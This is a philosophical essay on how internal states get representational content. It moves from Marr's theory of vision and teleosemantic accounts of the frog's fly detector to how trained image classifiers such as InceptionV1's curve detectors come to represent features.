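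Gabriel Segal replied that Marr's theory assigns narrow content, which physical duplicates share even in different environments. Egan reports that Segal interpreted the early states that Marr labels "edge" this way. These states correlate reliably with properties of the image. Egan sees no motivation for Segal's interpretation. A state does not represent properties of the image just because it correlates with them. Marr also wanted to explain how people recover the shapes of things in front of them, and content that leaves out the surroundings does not help explain this.

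Francescotti thinks Marr's theory is neutral between the two sides. Even a scientist who identified mental states with brain states would have to list the conditions under which vision works, because it fails in total darkness. That scientist would mention the environment but not use it to decide which state is which. This is a fair objection to any argument that goes directly from Marr's references to the environment to Burge's conclusion. It is less effective against Burge's point about how Marr chose the contents, since someone who chooses contents based on what a system reliably detects will choose different ones if the system reliably detects something else.

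Morton accepts that the environment affects the content but adds that it does not affect the processing. The rules for matching dots between the eyes operate the same way whether or not the result is true. Morton also points out that a theory of vision has to explain mistakes, and that this requires a state to keep its content when its normal cause is missing. This is compatible with Burge's thought experiment, in which the normal cause is permanently different, because a shadow that triggers the state one evening does not change what normally triggers it.

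### The formula and the gloss

Egan takes a different view of what Marr's theory consists of, distinguishing between mathematical and cognitive content. A mechanism's states get their mathematical content from the function it computes, so an adder's states stand for numbers. The inputs of Marr's filter represent numbers in a grid, and its outputs represent rates of change across the grid. Cognitive content consists of things that matter for the ability under study, such as light, surfaces and edges in the case of vision.

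Egan holds that only the mathematical description is an essential part of the theory. She cites Marr, who called ∇²G "a precise specification of what the retina does" from a computational point of view. The filter would still compute this function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of an auditory system. The formula alone does not explain how anyone sees, so the theory also has to include facts about the normal environment, such as the fact that coinciding zero-crossings usually have a physical cause. In Egan's view, the formula and these facts together explain the system's success. She calls the further claim that a state "represents an edge" a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the question it was meant to answer.

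The philosopher Martin Davies imagined a component of the visual system, the visex, that calculates the shape of surfaces from the differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component in some creature's auditory system, the audex, calculates properties of sounds. Davies used the case against individualism, since the two components seem to represent different things. Egan argues that they are the same computational mechanism, because both creatures would behave exactly as before if a surgeon swapped the two. What each component represents depends on where it is installed, so on her view its content is not part of what makes it the mechanism it is.

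Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan and denies that internal states represent anything. He takes Marr's word "representation" to classify internal structures by their role in processing, just as "a unicorn picture" can name a type of picture even though there is no unicorn for it to depict. He thinks that talk of edges belongs to the informal presentation of the theory, and that notions such as error and solving a problem reflect our own interests. Egan replies that this reading is too permissive, because any state between input and output would count as a representation. She also thinks that Chomsky still needs some content, because describing a mechanism as computing a function already treats its states as standing for numbers. But she agrees that content about the world belongs to the informal presentation.

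### Visua and Twin Visua

To show how someone might choose between rival contents, Egan adapts an example of Segal's. Visua is a mechanism that computes depth from the two retinal images. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on Twin Earth, a planet where light behaves so differently that the same states vary with shadows instead. Tracking shadows helps creatures there see what is around them, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism.

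In Egan's story, a textbook author on Visua then has to prepare an edition to sell on both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" fits both, so the author invents a more general property, the "edgedow", which covers edges and shadows. The new edition sells badly, because readers on each planet need an appendix to find out how the mechanism helps them to see. Egan concludes that the best content to assign depends partly on who wants an explanation and what they want explained. "Edgedow" is also not narrow content in Segal's sense, since on a third planet the same mechanism might track something that is neither an edge nor a shadow.

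The example also makes it possible to see how much the assumption of success settles. The table compares four candidate contents for the state.

| Content assigned to the state | Accuracy on Earth | Accuracy on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| edge | usually accurate | usually inaccurate |
| shadow | usually inaccurate | usually accurate |
| edgedow | usually accurate | usually accurate |
| pattern in the retinal images | usually accurate | usually accurate |

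On Earth, the assumption that the system succeeds rules out "shadow" but leaves the other three. Specifying the task as seeing what is where in the surroundings also rules out a pattern on the retina, because a state that represented only that pattern, however accurately, would not account for success at the task. That leaves "edge" and "edgedow", and Egan treats the choice between them as a matter of convenience.

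Convenience may not be the only reason to prefer the content "edge" to "edgedow" (edge or shadow), because the two differ over when the state is in error. Egan notes that in low light on Earth, a shadow can put the mechanism into the state that edges normally cause. The state is then mistaken if it means "edge" but accurate if it means "edgedow", which is the disjunction problem again. Suppose that the animal swerves to avoid the shadow as if it were the side of a rock. The swerve wastes effort, and the animal would not have made it if it had told shadows and rocks apart. We can trace this failure to a false state if the content is "edge", whereas under "edgedow" the state is accurate and we would have to look for the mistake later in the process. The way the animal uses the state therefore gives a reason to prefer "edge" that does not depend on the audience for the explanation.

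An Ames room produces errors more systematically. Its walls and floor slope so that it looks rectangular from one peephole, and a person who walks from one corner to the other seems to grow or shrink. The visual system performs its usual calculations, but the room lacks the geometry that normally makes them reliable. Egan says we attribute misrepresentation in such cases because the mechanism carries out its mathematical task but fails at the task of seeing. She thinks that if a creature's normal environment were like an Ames room, and the calculations never helped it to see, the states might have no cognitive content.

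### Success and charity

The procedure in these examples resembles the principle of charity, which philosophers of language developed for interpreting people. Suppose a linguist meets speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist has to work out their beliefs and the meanings of their words at the same time, and could defend any translation by attributing enough strange beliefs to the speakers. The principle of charity limits this freedom. W. V. Quine advised translators to avoid translations that make speakers deny the obvious. Donald Davidson required interpretations to make speakers mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. David Lewis asked which beliefs and desires a person ought to have, given their history and evidence.

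Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, places these ideas in the interpretationist tradition, which holds that the correct assignment of content is the one that makes most sense of the agent. Siantonas concludes from the history of the principle that an interpreter should present people as believing well, which need not mean that their beliefs are true. For example, relying on the timetable boards at a station is a good habit even if the boards are occasionally wrong.

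In the low-light case, if charity meant only maximising truth, we would interpret Visua's state as "edge or shadow at dusk", which leaves no errors to explain. If we aim instead to interpret the system as doing well in its normal environment, "edge" is good enough, and its responses to shadows are mistakes of the sort a good method makes in bad light.

Philosophers debating Marr's theory use the word "success". Burge uses it to describe the theory, Morton has it in his title, and Egan thinks a theory of vision has to explain success at a task. "Charity" is a term from the literature on Quine, Davidson and Lewis, so applying it to Marr's theory draws a comparison. The comparison is closest for Burge. Morton notes that Burge finds some truth in the slogan that mistakes presuppose a background of accurate perception, and Davidson said much the same about beliefs.

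Unlike Davidson's interpreter, who can't start without assuming that speakers are mostly right, a vision scientist doesn't have to assume that animals see. Animals catch prey, land on branches and walk around trees, and an observer can record all this before assigning content to any internal state. Without such independent evidence, the method would be circular. One could interpret a stone's temperatures as correct answers to some problem and then cite their correctness as a reason for the interpretation.

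### Is content about the world only a gloss?

Several philosophers have replied that Egan gives worldly content too small a role. Lawrence Shapiro argued in the 1990s that she reduces Marr's theory to its algorithmic level. Shapiro thinks that explanations at the level of computational theory, which Marr considered most important, already refer to the properties of the scene that a visual process recovers. Egan can accept that they refer to such properties, since she includes facts about the environment in the theory. The remaining dispute is whether "this state represents an edge" adds anything to "edges normally cause this state, and the system uses it in this way".

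In *Representationalism Defended*, Mohan Matthen thinks that the content of a visual state explains how perceivers respond as well as why they succeed. Matthen considers a photograph-like display that looks like a sphere because of a trick of the lighting. The display and real spheres lead the visual system to compute the same thing, which Matthen calls C. People who reach for an object that produces C cup their hands, and if they see it on a slope, they expect it to roll. They have learned that spheres roll, but not that things that merely look like spheres do, so the expectation makes sense if they take the object to be a sphere. The evidence for the content therefore comes from what perceivers do. Matthen adds that if children everywhere develop these responses with little exposure to spheres, the link between C and spheres is part of the visual system, not an interpretation added from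 outside.

This is the same kind of evidence as the swerve around the shadow, and it is the best reason to think that content is more than a matter of presentation. It applies most easily to whole perceivers, which have a rich set of responses. It is harder to apply to a single zero-crossing, which does not produce behavior such as cupping the hands.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards and tries to meet them with a real case. Egan requires that scientists use content to distinguish types of state, and that some natural relation, not the convenience of scientists, determine the content. Heemskerk's case is a 2017 study in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from face-selective cells in macaques. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. Each cell had a preferred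 direction, or axis, in this 50-dimensional space, and its response depended on the dot product of the face with that axis. In a simplified version with one number for shape and one for appearance, a face might be (3, 2). Its dot product is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3 for a cell with the axis (1, 0), and 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 for a cell with the axis (0, 1). Heemskerk argues that both types of cell compute the same function, a dot product, and that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by content, as shape cells and appearance cells.

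Egan can answer that taking the dot product with (1, 0) and with (0, 1) are different mathematical functions, just as adding 2 and adding 3 are. Heemskerk anticipates this and replies that only the cell's measured responses to faces explain why an axis has the values it has, and no mathematical principle does. This is true, but it shows only that the explanation needs facts about faces, and Egan already allows for facts about what normally causes a state.

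Heemskerk's second argument, which is more useful, proposes restricting a cell's content to what the rest of the brain, and not just a scientist, can decode from it. A change in information that the rest of the system cannot decode would make no difference to what the system does. This limit comes from the system and not from anyone's interests, but it is difficult to apply. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from about 200 cells, but whether the monkey's brain decodes the cells in the same way still needs testing.

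Egan has since restated her position in a 2025 book, which she summarizes in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She says that no special relation has to hold between a state and what it represents, that the same state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose. One such purpose is to sort the runs of a process into accurate ones and mistakes, so a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss. She now calls the facts that explain success without a gloss the ecological component of the theory. She also extends the practical attitude to mathematical content, writing that there is little point in asking whether a structure in the motor system really represents a particular vector, as long as describing it that way captures the causal organization.

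A reader of the summary objected that interpretation comes first, because scientists cannot pick out the relevant facts about the environment until they have decided what the system is doing. Egan agreed that scientists begin with an ability that they describe in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is. But she answered that this does not mean their explanation of the ability has to use content as well. Her reply is logically correct, and it means that the choice of task comes first in her account.

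Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a difficulty for the mathematical description, which Egan regards as free of worldly content. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high if at least one of its two inputs is high. The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for 1, but AND if low voltage stands for 1, because its output is low only if both inputs are low. Shagrir connects the gate to touch sensors on a robot's hand. If high voltage indicates pressure, the output indicates pressure on the left or the right, and we explain the arm's movement by OR. If low voltage indicates pressure, the output indicates pressure on both sides, and we explain the movement by AND. If the content of the signals decides which function the gate computes, and that content is only a gloss, then the mathematical description is partly a gloss as well.

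The simplest version of this trick doesn't change the formula for Marr's filter. If we swap light and dark in the example row by subtracting every brightness from 100, the second differences change from 40 and −40 to −40 and 40. The output is reversed along with the input, so the formula stays the same. Other relabellings do change it. If the signals that enter the filter stand for the logarithm of the brightness, the same mechanism no longer computes the Laplacian of the blurred brightness. Shagrir notes that some philosophers look for the deciding facts in a gate's causal connections or its environment instead of in content, but on either view the formula depends on more than the mechanism itself.

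### The rule and its conditions

Burge and Egan disagree about the status of worldly content, but they would assign nearly the same contents to Marr's states on nearly the same evidence. Both follow the rule that a state should be given the content under which its role in the system helps to explain how the system succeeds at its task in its normal environment. On Earth, this rule assigns the content "edge" to Visua's state. It also counts the response to a shadow at dusk as an error, because the success to be explained occurs in better light.

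A researcher has to know the task to apply the rule. Someone who removed the visex from a creature's head and examined it on a bench could work out its formula, but not whether its states represent surfaces or sounds. An image classifier's labels specify a task only for the whole network, so the researcher also has to find out how later layers use a unit's activity.

The rule also requires specifying a normal environment, because the same state means "edge" on Earth and "shadow" on Twin Earth. Marr could take the normal environment for granted, since he was writing about animals that live among solid, mostly rigid objects in daylight. For a network, the choice of normal environment is open to dispute, and it becomes pressing when a classifier has learned to rely on cues that later stop occurring together.

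Finally, the network must actually succeed at its task, and the evidence for that success must not depend on the contents it is used to justify. A classifier's accuracy on new photographs provides such evidence for the network as a whole. A classifier with random weights fails at the task, so the rule assigns no content to its units, even if one unit's weights happen to match Marr and Hildreth's formula exactly.

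## The frog's fly detector: whether training gives a feature a function

An interpreter who assigns content by assuming that a system succeeds has to decide what the system's task is and which environment is normal for it. Many philosophers prefer a theory that doesn't depend on an interpreter. They hold that a state's content depends on its function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood, and that history determines what the function is. These theories are called teleosemantics, and their standard example is a frog that snaps at flies.

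### What the frog's eye responds to

Frogs hunt by sight, but Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) report in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve among motionless insects, yet leap at any small thing that moves like one. To find out what the eye sends to the brain, they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. Earlier researchers had mostly flashed spots of light at the retina, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to show the frog things it might eat or flee from. They placed an aluminium hemisphere around the eye and used a magnet on the outside to move objects across the inner surface.

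Lettvin and his colleagues found four types of fibre in the frog's optic nerve. One type responds to sharp contrasts, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth type, the net convexity detectors, impressed them most. Such a fibre might cover a patch of the visual field 7 degrees wide. It did not respond when a dark square 8 degrees across moved through the patch edge first, but it responded well when a corner went first. It responded best to a dark object about half as wide as the patch, and how much darker the object was than the background hardly mattered.

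In another test, Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog's eye, and the fibre stayed silent. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

These responses don't distinguish a fly from anything else of the right size, darkness and motion. If an experimenter flicks a dark pellet past a frog, the frog snaps at it. Philosophers usually treat the eye, the fibres and the parts of the brain that trigger the snap as a single detector, and ask what its active state represents.

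### Fly, food or small dark thing

The answer determines which snaps are mistakes:

| Content of the state | Snap at a fly | Snap at an edible beetle | Snap at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly | accurate | mistaken | mistaken |
| frog food | accurate | accurate | mistaken |
| small, dark, moving thing | accurate | accurate | accurate |

Jerry Fodor argued that evolution cannot determine whether the frog's detector represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If nearly all such things in a pond are flies, a tendency to snap at them is also a tendency to snap at flies, and it is equally useful under either description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the usual reply that selection favours a trait for only some of its effects. Hearts both pump and thump, for example, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. This reply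 rules out side effects, but it does not settle the frog's case, because being nutritious and being small, dark and moving both mattered to survival. Ancestral frogs caught nutritious things by responding to small, dark, moving ones.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and he saw a similar difficulty in certain ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them steer them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them upwards, and they die. The magnets inside them have failed if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature's states have determinate contents only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Otherwise a state might just as well represent the nearer cause,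 or a list of nearer causes. By that standard, a frog with one inborn way of detecting prey would not determinately represent food. Dretske later seems to have dropped the learning requirement for content in general.

Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the system that uses the signal, which she calls the consumer. In the frog, this is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Millikan asks what had to be true on the occasions when ancestral versions of this mechanism kept frogs alive. There had to be food where the tongue landed, so she concludes that the signal represents frog food, even if it was often wrong. Critics objected that the food also had to be free of infection, so the content should include that too. Millikan replied that the frog's eye never received any information about infection, so it could not have had the function of signalling that food was uninfected.

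Karen Neander applies much the same thought to nutrition. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that a visual system has, and the frog's visual system is sensitive to visible properties, not nutritional value, so the content is something like "small, dark, moving thing". She rules out the light on the retina as the content because responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. On her theory, the frog sees the pellet correctly but gets no nutrition from it. The frog can still misperceive, as when one with brain damage attacks the experimenter's hand.

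Pietroski's invented species, the kimu, shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, like the rising sun, and this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, since that is what helped the kimu survive, while Neander's implies that it represents red. Pietroski thinks "red" is clearly right, because a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to see a red flag.

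A similar choice arises for a network. Suppose a unit responds to a long-legged brown outline, and later layers use its activity to produce the output "horse". Millikan's method would give the unit the content "horse", while Neander's would give it "long-legged brown outline". Researchers who name units after the images that activate them are in effect closer to Neander's method.

In all three theories, error is possible because a thing can fail to do what it is for. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands helped their owners survive by doing so. Likewise, a state can have the function of indicating food even when no food is there. Under charitable interpretation, somebody has to specify a task before any state can count as mistaken, whereas on these theories the frog's ancestry sets the standard, whether or not anyone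 studies frogs. But the ancestry has to be specific enough to settle which of the rival contents the frog's state has, and David Papineau, who also holds a teleological theory, accepts that it may not be specific enough in simple creatures.

### Does gradient descent select?

John Wentworth and Steve Petersen apply this approach to interpretability in a dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. They imagine a direction in a network's activation space that stands for horses but is sometimes active for a cow at night. A researcher who looks only at correlations will conclude that the direction has several unrelated meanings, when the network has misrepresented the cow as a horse. According to the dialogue, the researcher should find out what training optimised the direction for, not just what it does. Wentworth is not convinced this is the right account of function, but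 thinks it at least addresses misrepresentation.

Whether training can give a feature a function depends on how closely training resembles selection. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring. A network in training has no offspring, and the learning rule calculates each change to the weights instead of trying out variants. But philosophers have long accepted other sources of function. Dretske appealed to conditioning, and Justin Garson argued that a process can create functions just by retaining some items and not others, as when a developing brain keeps some connections and loses the rest.

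The mathematics of a training step shows how close the resemblance is. Suppose a unit with activation a raises the network's score for "horse" through a weight v, and the network gives "horse" the probability p. With the loss L = −log(probability of the correct label), one step changes v as follows:

label "horse": v ← v + η(1 − p)a

any other label: v ← v − ηpa

Let a = 2 and η = 0.1. After a photograph of a horse for which p was 0.6, v rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08. After a photograph of a cow for which p was 0.3, it falls by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06. If v is positive and the unit affects no other output, its incoming weights also change, making the unit more active for that horse and less active for that cow. The unit comes to respond as it does because of how its earlier responses affected the loss. Larry Wright's analysis of functions requires the same pattern. He holds that a thing has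 the function of producing an effect if it is there because it produces that effect.

One difference from natural selection remains. As a reader of the dialogue pointed out, the pressure applies to the whole network, not necessarily to its parts. Another reader observed that a network could recognise objects perfectly with units that each respond to unrelated things, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. The formulas support this worry. Suppose our unit is active for a cow at night, but other units recognise the cow and push p down to 0.01. The step then lowers v by only 0.002, a thirtieth of the earlier correction. Training hardly corrects a unit's response when the rest of the network compensates for it. Gradient descent acts on every weight separately, so units can acquire functions of their own, but those functions depend on what the other units were doing at the time.

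### Shea's account and the horse unit

Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics best suits trained systems. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) asks how a representation can have a meaning that does not come from an outside interpreter. His answer starts from the idea of task functions. A system has a task function if it produces some outcome robustly, over a range of inputs and circumstances, and some process has stabilised that behaviour. The process can be natural selection, learning with feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to the organism's own persistence.

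The content of an internal state is then the relation to the world that explains this stabilised success. The relation is usually a correlation, but it can also be a structural correspondence, like that between a map and a town. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, illustrates the account with people who learn to sort images into two kinds, A and B. They develop internal units that operate between detecting visual properties and responding, and the activity of these units corresponds to particular images. Because this correspondence holds during training, their answers are often right, and the rewards for right answers entrench the procedure. The units therefore represent those images.

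The same reasoning applies to the horse unit from the disjunction problem, which was active for 90 horses and 18 cows at night. Suppose these animals appeared in training photographs and the unit's activity always raised the score for "horse". This lowered the loss for the 90 horses but increased it for the 18 cows, and after each increase the next step pushed the weights the other way. Although the unit's activity is a more reliable sign of "horse or cow at night" than of "horse", its correlation with horses is what explains why the network came to label photographs well. The unit therefore represents "horse", and its 18 responses to cows are errors.

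The unit's activity also correlates with grass, but that correlation explains the network's success only because horses often stand on grass. Shea requires a correlation that explains success without depending on another correlation, so the unit's content is not "grass".

These verdicts depend on the details of training. If the training set contained cows at night and other units reliably cancelled the response to them, then the network labelled those photographs correctly. The best explanation of its success might well mention a unit for "horse or cow at night" and others that correct it. If the training set contained no cows at night, the unit's response correlated equally well with "horse" and with "horse or cow at night", and it is unclear how success could favour one of them. A reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue made the same point about brains. A response to cows at night might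 never have been selected against, because no ancestor had ever seen a cow at night. The reader suggested looking forward instead, and counting the response as a malfunction if later selection or correction would remove it. But there may be no later correction for a network whose weights no longer change.

Rupert objects more generally that the sciences of the mind do not aim to explain success. In his view, they explain why people's behaviour differs from what chance would predict, and much of that behaviour neither succeeds nor fails at anything. For example, people who have been shown "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when they list pieces of furniture, and psychologists still use representations to explain such results. The objection is reasonable against a theory of human minds, but it is weaker for image classifiers, because the loss defines success for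 them and training changes them only in response to it.

### A network without a history

If content depends on history, something with the right structure but no history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. This duplicate, Swampman, would talk to Davidson's friends, and they would notice nothing wrong. But because nothing ever selected or trained the states of his brain, teleosemantics implies that he would have no beliefs, which many people find very hard to believe.

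Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembled a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, with a needle on the dashboard that did not move as the tank filled. The needle would not be a broken fuel gauge, though we might call it one, because nobody designed it to measure anything. Millikan and Neander answer that intuitions cannot settle the matter. People once would have called any clear, drinkable liquid water, and they would have been wrong about one with a different chemical composition.

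Shea's reply partly answers the objection. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, on Shea's account, Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings, gets feedback and develops stable patterns of success. They conclude that a system does not need an evolutionary past to represent things.

The reply works less well for some networks. Training starts from random weights, which could, by a very unlikely coincidence, match the final weights of a good trained classifier. The untrained network would then label photographs as accurately as the trained one. A charitable interpreter would assign the same contents to both, since both succeed, but Shea's account gives contents only to the trained one. Unlike Swampman, the untrained network would not acquire contents through learning if its owner used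 it without further training. Its owner might keep it because it worked well, which is a kind of selection, but that would select the whole network without changing any of its units.

An ordinary copy of a trained network does not raise this problem, because its weights come from the training of the original. A practical difficulty is that many researchers study networks whose training data they have never seen. If a unit's content depends on what training favoured, these researchers may be unable to find out what the unit represents, even though they can establish what it does.

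### Photographs that people took and labelled

In *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Dimitri Coelho Mollo questioned whether theories built for animals apply to networks at all. He raised two difficulties. The first is that training may not be genuine learning, or not the kind that can create representational functions. The second is that a frog's eye receives light from flies, while a network receives texts and photographs, which are representations that people have already made. Its features might then represent only how certain groups of people represent the world, not the world itself.

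Coelho Mollo considers it unlikely that the existing theories apply unchanged. He finds it plausible that they apply with modifications. Anyone modifying them would have to show both that a connection to the world through people is enough and that training favours features because of facts about the world. A new theory is also possible, but it might turn out to be a modified version of an old one. If it were entirely new, researchers would have less reason to borrow the methods of cognitive science.

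For text, one detailed application of teleosemantics reaches a conclusion close to the one he worries about. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to an algorithm that turns words into vectors, and argues that the vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the vector for "horse" would be about how that word is used.

Photographs are different, because light from the horse produces the image whatever the photographer believes. People choose what to photograph and how to frame it, but a camera connects a network to horses in much the same way as a lens connects a retina to them. The labels are a more serious difficulty, because in the formulas for the training step, the sign of the change depends on the label and not on the animal. If someone labels a mule "horse", the step strengthens the response to the mule, so strictly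 speaking, training rewards agreement with the people who wrote the labels.

Shea's test applies here too. Labellers who look carefully write "horse" because there is a horse, so a full explanation of the network's success has to mention horses, but if their labels follow a convention or a shared mistake, the explanation only has to mention the labellers. A unit trained on photographs of mules that everyone calls horses represents something like "what these people call a horse". Features may therefore represent the world for some categories and human opinion for others.

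### Past training or present use

One reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue rejects the appeal to origins altogether and holds that activity in a "horse" neuron is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. On this view, an observer who sees a cow at night and confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse is wrong. But if the observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, there is no mistake, and for that observer the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". The reader also wants to count perceptions of stars and comets as right or wrong, although telling them apart has never mattered to anyone's survival.

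Theories that treat learning as a source of functions can deal with the case of the comets. The point about predictions is harder to answer, and it resembles the evidence from the animal that swerves around a shadow. But a prediction of brown fur can be false only if it is already about brown fur, so the proposal relies on contents that it does not explain. The proposal works best for a network that predicts its own next input, such as the next frame of a video, because the predicted numbers can be compared directly with the ones that arrive. An image classifier predicts only the label, and people set the standard for whether that label is correct.

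Iwan Williams accepts that people supply the standard. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), he replaces training history with deployment functions. A system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if the users don't know how the component works. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but Williams argues that forming them was still the minerals' function because it served the purpose of the concrete. Similarly, if a unit helps a classifier by carrying information about horses, it misrepresents when it is active and no horse is present, whatever happened in training. Williams thinks this account suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know how a model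 performs its current tasks.

The lucky network would therefore have contents as soon as somebody used it. Deployment can also determine what counts as an error when training did not. Suppose a farm takes a classifier trained only on daylight photographs and connects it to a night camera to look for escaped horses. The unit's response to a cow is then an error, although nothing in its training made it one. But if a photo library uses an identical copy to find pictures of any large animal, the same response to the same cow is a success. On Williams's account, then, a unit can have different contents in two copies of a network with the same weights and training. His view is close to Egan's, but he ties content to the purposes of the people who use a system rather than those of the people who explain it.

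## Curve detectors in an image classifier

The horse unit in these arguments is imaginary, so its responses can be stipulated, but researchers have to find out what a real unit responds to. The most thorough attempt concerns ten units in InceptionV1, the classifier that Olah and colleagues examined unit by unit. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected the work to take a week, but it took months. In *Curve Detectors*, they argued that each of the ten units detects curves of a particular orientation.

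They chose curves because researchers disagreed about how much of a network is meaningful. Most accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but many doubted that units in later layers actually detect ears or cars. Curve detectors fall between these cases, only a few layers from the pixels, and artificial curves are easy to draw. The ten units are in layer mixed3b (3b for short), and according to Olah and colleagues they respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels.

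Cammarata and colleagues divided the statement that these units detect curves into four claims:

- Causality: the units respond to curves and not to something else that often accompanies them.
- Generality: they respond to curves of many radii, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: they have no second, unrelated job.
- Family: together they cover all orientations.

### Synthesised images and photographs

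One test is feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels x in the direction that raises the unit's activation a:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Feature visualization resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image is changed to make a unit respond more strongly. For the curve units, it always produced curves, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded differences between the images. This is evidence that one of the units, 3b:379, is not a clock detector, although many of the photographs that most excite it show clocks. If the unit depended on hands or numerals, the procedure should have added them.

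A synthesised image shows only what excites a unit most, so Cammarata and colleagues also looked at photographs across the whole range of activation. Unit 3b:379 is active in 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat, interrupted or slightly rotated. When the unit's total input was near zero, the images were mostly straight lines or had no arcs. The most negative inputs came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. These results rule out a second type of image that excites the unit as strongly as curves do, unless that type is rare.

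Weak activations are harder to interpret because most of the images that cause them do not obviously contain curves. They are also far more common than strong ones, so Cammarata and colleagues measured how much each type of image contributes to the unit's average activation. Two images that each produce an activation of 50 contribute as much as 100 images that each produce an activation of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise.

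They supported this explanation with attribution. The unit's total is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, 3a, so one can calculate each earlier unit's contribution and synthesise an image that displays them all. For many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, this revealed subtle curves, and the article suggests that the unit is better than people at finding them. But the display is not fully independent evidence, because many of the contributing units in 3a are themselves curve detectors and would add a curve to it even if noise had activated them. When the unit's response conflicted with Cammarata's label, Cammarata and colleagues mostly assumed that the unit was right, which is an example of charitable interpretation.

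### Drawn curves and corners

Photographs rarely contain clean curves and are not labelled with radius or orientation, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, as neuroscientists do when they study visual cells. Some of these drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The unit responded to a wide range of radii, and changes of colour made little difference. These responses show that the unit does not depend on clocks, or on any texture or background that accompanies curves in photographs.

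The unit might still respond to any shape with a line at the right angle. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew corners and then rounded them in steps. A corner excited the unit somewhat when either side lined up with the preferred curve, but the strongest response increased with each step towards a smooth arc. Straight edges also produced a partial response in a narrow band of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is treated as a curve with an infinite radius.

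Researchers tested whether the curve detectors form a family by rotating images that excited one of them. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose, so the units seem to detect rotated versions of the same thing. The units left gaps in the range of orientations they covered, but some units that respond to two very different orientations partly filled these gaps.

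The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change a detector's activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues describe the detectors as fragile.

### Following the weights

All these tests rely on samples of images, which can miss something, whereas the weights determine the response to every possible image. Olah and colleagues describe how each of the simpler curve detectors in 3a feeds into each unit in 3b through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the preferred curve, and if they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

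In a simplified version, the arc crosses five positions, and each position has a weight of +1 for a short curve in the right orientation and −1 for one in the opposite orientation. A complete arc gives a total of 5, a single fragment gives 1, and the opposite curve gives −5, which the unit outputs as 0. This explains why the curves that differ most from the preferred orientation produce the most negative totals.

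Olah and colleagues inspected the weights and found no sign of a second cause of activity, although they could not explain many smaller weights. This makes a large second cause unlikely, but it does not rule out an effect from many small weights acting together.

The next layer combines the outputs of the curve units into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, so the network probably uses its information about curves, which a successful probe alone would not show. To find out how much the final labels depend on the curve units, one would still have to suppress them and count the additional mistakes.

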